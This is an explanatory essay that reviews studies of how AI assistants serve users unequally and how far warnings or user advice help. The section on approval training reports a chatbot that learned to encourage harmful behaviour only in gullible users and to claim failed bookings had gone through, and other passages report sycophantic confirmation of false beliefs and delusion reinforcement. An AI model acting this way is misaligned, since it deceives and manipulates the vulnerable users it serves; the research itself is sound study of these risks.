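How well a person writes may matter more than who they say they are. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) produced more and less fluent English versions of real requests for writing help. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and had another model rate the replies from 1 to 5. They scored several aspects of each request's fluency on a four-point scale, and a one-point improvement in one aspect came with a rating 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. The difference between the bottom and top of the scale on one aspect would therefore be 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

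The ratings measured how good the replies were, not whether they were true. Content, meaning how relevant and well developed the request was, had one of the largest effects. Requests that score badly on content often lack detail, so missing information may explain part of the apparent penalty for poor English. Zhou and colleagues also found that the models rarely copied users' spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies.

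People who write in a language other than English can receive more false answers, depending on the subject. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested models on statistics about Nigeria, with 100 questions in each language. Leading models were most accurate in English, followed by Nigerian Pidgin, then Hausa and Igbo, then Yorùbá. This order matched the amount of web text in each language.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), by contrast, found no detectable overall difference between Persian and English on engineering questions. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using identical mathematical notation in both languages probably helped. But for some models, up to a fifth of the answers were right in one language and wrong in the other. If the totals are equal, half of those were right only in Persian and half only in English. A Persian-speaking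 student may therefore get a wrong answer that an English-speaking one would not, although neither is worse off on average.

### Training a model to be warm

Developers often train assistants to sound friendly and caring. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested how this affects accuracy. They collected 3,667 pairs of user messages and replies, rewrote each reply to sound warmer without changing its content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the results. They compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

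The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The abstract puts the increase at 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average in the paper's main analysis is 7.4. The increase depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 to 7.4, depending on the analysis |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
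| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warmth training increased wrong answers by about five more per 100 questions for users who sounded sad than for users who added nothing to their questions. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. Accuracy fell slightly less for deferential users than for others, which is surprising because in the Claude conversations described above, signs of harm were most strongly linked to users who treated the AI as an authority.

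These figures compare warm models with the original models, so they don't show that an ordinary model makes more errors when someone is sad. The sadness was also a sentence added to a test question. A person in real distress might write for an hour before asking anything, which could have a larger or smaller effect.

Warmth itself seems to be the cause. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations but with cold, direct replies, error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. Instructing those two models to be warm, without further training, also raised errors, but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

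Distressed people therefore have the most to lose from warmth training. They may also be the most likely to choose a warm assistant, since companies design companion apps to provide comfort.

### Training a model to win approval

Companies can also train a model directly on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The training repeated four steps:

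1. The model replied to a large number of simulated users.
2. Another model, playing the users, gave the replies a thumbs up or thumbs down.
3. Training made the model more likely to produce the kinds of reply that users approved of.
4. The updated model talked to users again.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made 2% of them "gameable", meaning they gave a thumbs up to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The users' background information suggested that these people were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the other 98% were independent. After training, the model encouraged the harmful behaviour in the gameable 2% and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to do this even when no one was described as gullible, as long as something else in the background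 information distinguished the two groups.

The experiment used only simulated users, who were much easier to tell apart than real ones would be. Llama-3-8B is also a small, old model, though Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour emerge in larger Gemma models too. The experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to single people out without anyone intending it, but not that any commercial assistant has learned to do so. Thumbs-up ratings of Claude conversations suggest that real users do sometimes approve of replies that may harm them.

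Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot booked tickets. There, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking, whereas without the filter it had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through.

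### Why average scores can hide the problem

If only a small share of users receive worse answers, the effect on the average is tiny. For a share *p* of users whose error rate is *d* points higher than everyone else's:

rise in the average error rate = *p* × *d*

If 2% of users face an error rate 50 percentage points higher than everyone else's, the average error rate rises by one point. A 500-question test with a score near 80% couldn't reliably detect that increase, because chance can move the score by about 3.5 points in either direction.

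Most standard tests would miss even that one point, because their questions contain nothing about the person asking. A model that behaves badly only when a user sounds dependent will pass them. The therapy chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were gameable scored the same on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety examples improved such models' scores, but they still gave harmful replies to vulnerable users.

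The warm models also performed about as well as their originals on two popular tests, one of broad knowledge and one of mathematics, although the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen little reason for concern. To find the problem, developers need to ask the same questions with and without signs of sadness, poor English or a mistaken belief, and report the results for each group separately.

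### What users leave out and what they overlook

A model can treat everyone alike and still help some people much less than others. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to act out at home. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before replying. A fourth group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or their own knowledge. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

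Given the full scenarios, the models did very well at naming a relevant condition. People who used them did not.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

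On average, the figure fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the user's answer.

Incomplete descriptions help explain the first loss. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the user never added more symptoms. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the answers could be. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

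The second loss is larger and more relevant to being misled. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random. They also listed fewer conditions than the models suggested, which gave them fewer chances to include a correct one.

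People without a language model were better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds were 1.76 times those of people with one, which implies that they succeeded at most about 48% of the time. But the groups did not reliably differ in whether they chose the right action, which matters more to a patient. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The trial ran in autumn 2024, and newer models might ask better questions or rank their suggestions more clearly. Better test scores alone wouldn't show that they do, because on some scenarios the models in the trial scored above 80% on related medical exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using them gave the right answer. When the researchers replaced participants with simulated patients, 60.7% of the simulated patients named a relevant condition, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. This is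 another reason to be cautious about the simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

Novices are the most likely to leave out important details, because they don't know which symptoms matter. The trial had no group of doctors, so it didn't measure how much worse novices fare than doctors. Its participants were only imagining their symptoms, so it also couldn't show whether distress makes the problem worse. A man with real chest pain might describe it more fully than someone acting it out, or he might be too frightened to answer the model's questions.

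### Are experts spared?

Experts avoid some of these problems because they know which details to include and are better able to choose among several suggestions. They may also get slightly better answers about their own field. In the tests by Akpinar and colleagues, a self-description that fitted the topic raised accuracy on medical research questions by about 3 to 7 points for three of the six models.

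But even doctors can fail to get the benefit of a capable model, as the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues did.

Experts also ask harder questions, which models get wrong more often. When users said nothing about themselves, DeepSeek-R1 gave wrong answers to about 7% of the general knowledge questions and 37% of the expert-level science questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still got about one in five questions wrong on the Iranian doctoral exams. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but experts can respond by asking harder ones.

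An expert with a mistaken hunch may also get wrong answers because she mentions it. In the experiment on warmth, both the original and warm models made more errors when the question included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" in a question about the capital of France. Someone who knows a field well often has an opinion before she asks, while a novice may have none to include. If the expert's opinion is wrong and she includes it in her question, the assistant is more likely to confirm it.

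Knowledge protects users even less when an assistant misreports something they can't see. In the booking simulation, only the chatbot received the error message, so a travel agent would have been no better than a first-time traveller at telling from the conversation that the booking had failed.

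## What should different users be told, and does the advice work?

Users can guard against many AI errors, but no advice would help the travel agent whose chatbot misreports a failed booking. The table lists the main findings, the advice that follows from each, and whether anyone has tested that or similar advice on people.

| Finding | User | Advice | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people often accept a wrong diagnosis and can't tell a good explanation from a poor one | Lay user | Check the answer against a separate source, however good the explanation sounds | Partly. Links to sources reduced overreliance, but few people opened them |
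| Lay people leave out symptoms | Lay user | Describe everything, then ask what else the assistant needs to know | Partly. After a lesson, pupils accepted fewer vague prompts |
| Lawyers and doctors accept plausible errors in their own field | Expert | Look up any citation or figure you can't confirm yourself | Not directly |
| Doctors also leave good advice unused | Expert | Write down your own answer first, and recheck both if they differ | Partly. Judging first made no clear difference to accuracy |
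| GPT-4 met objections with new figures and the same conclusion | Expert | Settle disputed points outside the chat | Not directly |
| Consulting an AI raises people's confidence even when it is wrong | Confident frequent user | Note how sure you are before you ask | Not directly |
| People keep trusting a bad assistant until they see its errors | Confident frequent user | Regularly ask it questions whose answers you can look up | Partly. Feedback worked, but researchers supplied it |
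| Assistants tend to offer evidence that fits the user's theory | Anyone with a theory | Leave your view out of the question, and ask for evidence on both sides | Partly. More people found a hidden rule when the AI gave them counterexamples |
| A chatbot can strengthen a delusion over a long exchange | User in distress | Stop the conversation and talk to someone you trust | Not directly |

### Choosing what to check

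Advice to be more sceptical would suit some users much better than others. Lay users have little basis for deciding which answers to doubt, so they mainly need a reliable place to check them. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians gained very little from using a model that outscored them, and more scepticism might have reduced that gain.

A frequent user has a different problem, because she can't check everything. A check is worth making when

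*q* × *k* × *L* > *t*

where *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *k* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the cost of acting on the error, and *t* is the cost of the check. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong and that a two-minute check catches 80% of errors. The check pays off if acting on an error would cost more than 2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 50 minutes. A lawyer should therefore look up every case she cites, while someone who wants a film recommendation needn't bother.

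People who overrate the assistant will misjudge when its answers are worth checking. The participants studied by Fernandes and colleagues thought ChatGPT by itself would get about one in ten law school problems wrong, but it got nearly one in three wrong. Based on their estimate, they would have skipped the same two-minute check unless an error lost them more than 25 minutes, when the right threshold was about 8.

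Users can also watch for signs of overreliance in their own habits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, describes how Liu and colleagues recorded 77 people solving quizzes, summarising articles and planning trips with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. People who over-relied most tended to copy whole paragraphs, start without reading the task properly and keep going back to the model. They also accepted misinformation after hesitating over it. Hesitating over a sentence is therefore a useful cue to check it.

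### Do warnings work?

The most familiar advice to users is the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Kıyak and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial with medical students using ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The warning made no clear difference to how much of ChatGPT's advice the students took. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed, although they are among the easiest for an organisation to add.

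To avoid an error, a user has to suspect the answer, check it successfully and act on what she finds. A general warning helps only with the first step, and it doesn't tell her which answer to suspect. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, discrediting AI as a source in advance reduced people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims an AI had written.

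A warning that does change behaviour can make people rely on an assistant too little. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and a warning makes people reject an extra 10% of its answers, regardless of whether they are right. Out of 1,000 answers, they avoid 10 errors but lose 90 right answers. The warning does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may be true for questions about drug doses, but it is unlikely for most everyday questions.

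Bo and colleagues gave 400 people a language model's advice on law school test questions and on estimating quantities in pictures. They tried three measures: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task. But the measures generally didn't help people follow good advice and reject bad advice, and some participants became more confident after making poor choices about when to rely on the model.

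Specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told people where a particular AI tended to fail, which helped them catch its errors and rely on it appropriately in three kinds of task. A user warned that "this assistant often miscounts items in long lists" knows what to check, unlike one warned only that "this assistant can make mistakes". But somebody first has to find out where the assistant fails, and a new version may fail elsewhere. Users can't easily identify these weaknesses themselves. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of consultants which suggests that even experts may struggle to tell which tasks an AI does badly.

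Companies may also weaken their own warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that organisations that post a disclaimer often advertise the same system as reliable, which invites customers to treat its answers as already checked.

### Do people use the evidence they are given?

Links to sources make answers easier to check and seem to reduce overreliance. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it listed sources, whereas explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

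But people in that experiment opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time, according to *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). Kim's team had also chosen links that led to accurate, high-quality pages, so part of the benefit may have come from how trustworthy the links looked. That is less reassuring outside an experiment, where a lawyer who sees a citation and feels no need to look it up is in more danger than one who sees no citation.

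Warren and colleagues removed most of the effort of checking by putting the evidence in the same window as the AI's answer. They asked 208 online workers to assess eight claims each, with help from an AI that gave a verdict, a certainty score and two documents. Some also saw a written explanation. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or decide that more research was needed.

Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. This measures what people said they found useful, which may differ from what made them more accurate.

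People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. If trust in AI makes people more likely to accept its errors, as Shaw and Nave's results suggest, the people who most need to check the documents may be the least inclined to. Advice to check the sources may therefore work best on people who would have checked them anyway.

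### Can people learn to question an assistant?

A two-hour workshop had some effect in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports a study of 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended the workshop. It taught them how language models work and why they can be wrong, and had them practise predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the reply and revising the prompt. Two days later, the pupils did six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important details.

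| | Without the workshop | With the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

The workshop group rejected more poor prompts and had modestly higher final scores. They also rejected slightly more good prompts, which would be a drawback if the difference were real, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.385).

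It is less clear whether the pupils had become more discerning or just more cautious. The gap between their acceptance rates for good and poor prompts was about 23 points with the workshop and 12.5 without it, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.228). There is stronger evidence that they learned to judge the replies. When rating whether an answer was correct, the workshop group distinguished more sharply between replies to good and poor prompts (p = 0.012).

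The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which took place at the end of the school year, and those who took it may have been more diligent. The study also tested only whether pupils noticed vague prompts and the poor answers such prompts tend to produce, so a pupil could do well and still accept a confident false answer to a clear question.

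Longer training doesn't guarantee protection either. The physicians tested by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of training and still scored worse with flawed advice. Practice at finding a model's mistakes may be more useful than knowing that it makes them, particularly if learners find out each time whether they were right. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a step toward this, a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked with a chatbot.

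### A traffic light for doctors

Qazi and several colleagues have since tested whether signals shown beside the advice can help when training isn't enough. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all trained in using language models. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

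Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues, which the trial's registry entry describes. The first was a line at the top of the panel showing how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. The second was a coloured signal for each case, which the researchers produced in three steps:

1. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation.
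2. The researchers averaged the three ratings.
3. They showed red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, the signals would work like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Ratings from the three models | Average | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |
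| 95%, 90%, 60% | 82% | Orange |
| 95%, 90%, 40% | 75% | Red |

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). In the earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues might recover around half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and designs.

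The cues probably helped, but the interval includes a very small benefit. The trial also tested both cues together, so the benefit could have come from either one. And the overall score combines cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice. If the cues had raised scores by 20 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by 5 on the sound ones, the average gain would have been 7.5 points, almost the same as the reported result. We would need separate results for the sound cases to tell whether the cues caused under-reliance.

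According to the registry entry, the researchers also planned to examine whether the cues' effect depended on a physician's experience. If naive users fare worst even within one profession, less experienced physicians should accept more of the flawed advice and have more to gain from the cues. The trial's abstract reports only the overall difference.

Even with a full analysis, 72 people are probably too few to settle the question. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 3.2 points for the overall effect. If the researchers split the physicians into halves by experience, the standard error for the difference in effect between the halves would be about twice that, or 6.4 points. The cues would have to help one half about 12.5 points more than the other for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

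The signal may also work less well on real errors. The researchers inserted these mistakes themselves, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. But models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake, and all three might then be confident in it. If a doctor imitates the method by asking two other assistants, their disagreement is a good reason to look again, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached their conclusions separately.

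### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves before they can accept an AI's answer. Usually, they must give their own answer before they see the AI's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs in 2021, using an AI that suggested changes to meals and was sometimes wrong. The designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. On average, people with a higher need for cognition benefited more.

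Forcing everyone to stop and think may help least those who need it most. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking already consult AI less, and these people also seem to benefit more from the forced pause. One possible reason is that people who dislike the effort type in any answer to get past the screen. A design that everyone has to use could therefore widen the gap between careful and careless users, even if it reduces total errors.

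The experiment used a simple decision aid and predates ChatGPT, so its result may not apply to long conversations. Judging first made no clear difference to accuracy in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, but it takes little effort for an expert who already has an opinion. A lay user with no basis for a diagnosis has less to gain from guessing one, and might do better to write down all her symptoms before she opens the chat.

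### Assistants that tell and assistants that ask

An assistant might protect people better by asking questions than by giving answers, because people who work something out themselves may be able to do it again without help. The main evidence comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction.

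One study followed 67 people for a month. Participants saw news headlines with pictures, some real and some generated by AI, and judged which were real. They then discussed each item for up to nine rounds with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and could search the web. If a participant had judged wrongly, the chatbot tried to persuade them of the right answer. Afterwards, participants judged new items on their own.

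*The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, by Conner-Simons, reports that participants' accuracy at spotting fake news was 21% higher with a chatbot's help. But by week four, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. About a quarter felt they were getting better at spotting fake news even as their performance declined.

This would be epistemic harm from an assistant that gave good answers. The researchers had removed the six items their system got wrong, so participants had good reason to rely on it. The harm would appear only when they had to judge without it. But every participant used the chatbot, so boredom or harder items in the later weeks could explain some of the decline.

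The evidence comparing assistants that tell with assistants that ask is weaker than the evidence for the decline, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one or the other. They classified 24 features of the conversations and looked at which ones were associated with better unaided judgement afterwards. Guided questions were, and so was what they call "deep probing", in which the chatbot gently challenged someone who was heading for the wrong answer. Danry concludes that assistants that give direct answers are more likely to foster reliance, and that asking questions takes more time and effort.

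Causation may partly run the other way. Someone who gives thoughtful replies is likely to draw more questions from a chatbot, and may also be better at judging news without help. A fair test would randomly assign people to one type of assistant or the other and compare their unaided accuracy a month later.

Advising users to have an assistant question them before it answers makes sense if they want to learn something. It makes less sense for someone who needs a train time, or for a frightened person with chest pain. Even learners can still be misled, because an assistant that is wrong about something can use leading questions to steer them to the same mistake, and they may hold a conclusion more firmly if they think they reached it themselves.

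### Can advice reach someone in crisis?

None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review tested people in a mental health crisis, so the answer depends more on reasoning than on trials.

Most advice requires a user to doubt an answer, check it and accept the result. A crisis can make each of these steps harder. Suppose that a calm user has an 80% chance of managing each step once she has managed the one before. Her chance of managing all three is

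0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

If a crisis halves each chance to 40%, the figure falls to about 6%. The numbers are invented, but they show how advice that works fairly well for most people could do almost nothing for someone who has not slept for four days. A delusion may also give the user a reason to reject the advice. If he believes his family are spying on him, a suggestion to ask them will sound like part of the plot.

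Allan Brooks did try to check, but he kept asking the same chatbot. A different AI eventually helped him out of the delusion, so more specific advice, such as "never ask a chatbot whether it is misleading you", might have sent him elsewhere sooner. James recognised his own situation when he read about Brooks. This suggests that information can sometimes reach a person in the middle of a delusional spiral, perhaps more easily as a story about someone else than as a warning. Two cases are very weak evidence, though, and people such stories didn't reach are less likely to talk to a journalist.

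It makes more sense to give the advice before a crisis begins. Someone with bipolar disorder could agree with her partner, while she is well, that she will stop using chatbots at night if she starts sleeping badly. Her psychiatrist could ask about chatbot use as routinely as about alcohol. Both ideas are untested, but neither depends on her having good judgement during a crisis, when it is weakest.

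Developers can also design the product to intervene during the conversation. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish measures that improve the answers from measures that change how users respond to them. Better answers have a clear advantage for people in crisis because they require nothing from the user. If OpenAI's measurement of the improvement between two versions of GPT-5 is even roughly right, that improvement probably protected more people in crisis than any warning label could have.

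Relying on companies is also risky. A user who dislikes a more cautious assistant can switch to a companion app that agrees with him, so companies have a commercial reason to please users even when that harms them. Outside pressure may therefore be necessary. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, which the airline had argued was a separate entity. The case was about customer service rather than mental health, but the tribunal did not accept that a customer should bear the loss just because he could have found the correct information elsewhere on the airline's website.

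Other people can help in ways that neither advice nor the chatbot can. A chatbot receives only what the user types, but a user's sister may notice that he has stopped eating, missed work and talked to his phone all night. She can call a doctor without first persuading him that the chatbot is wrong.
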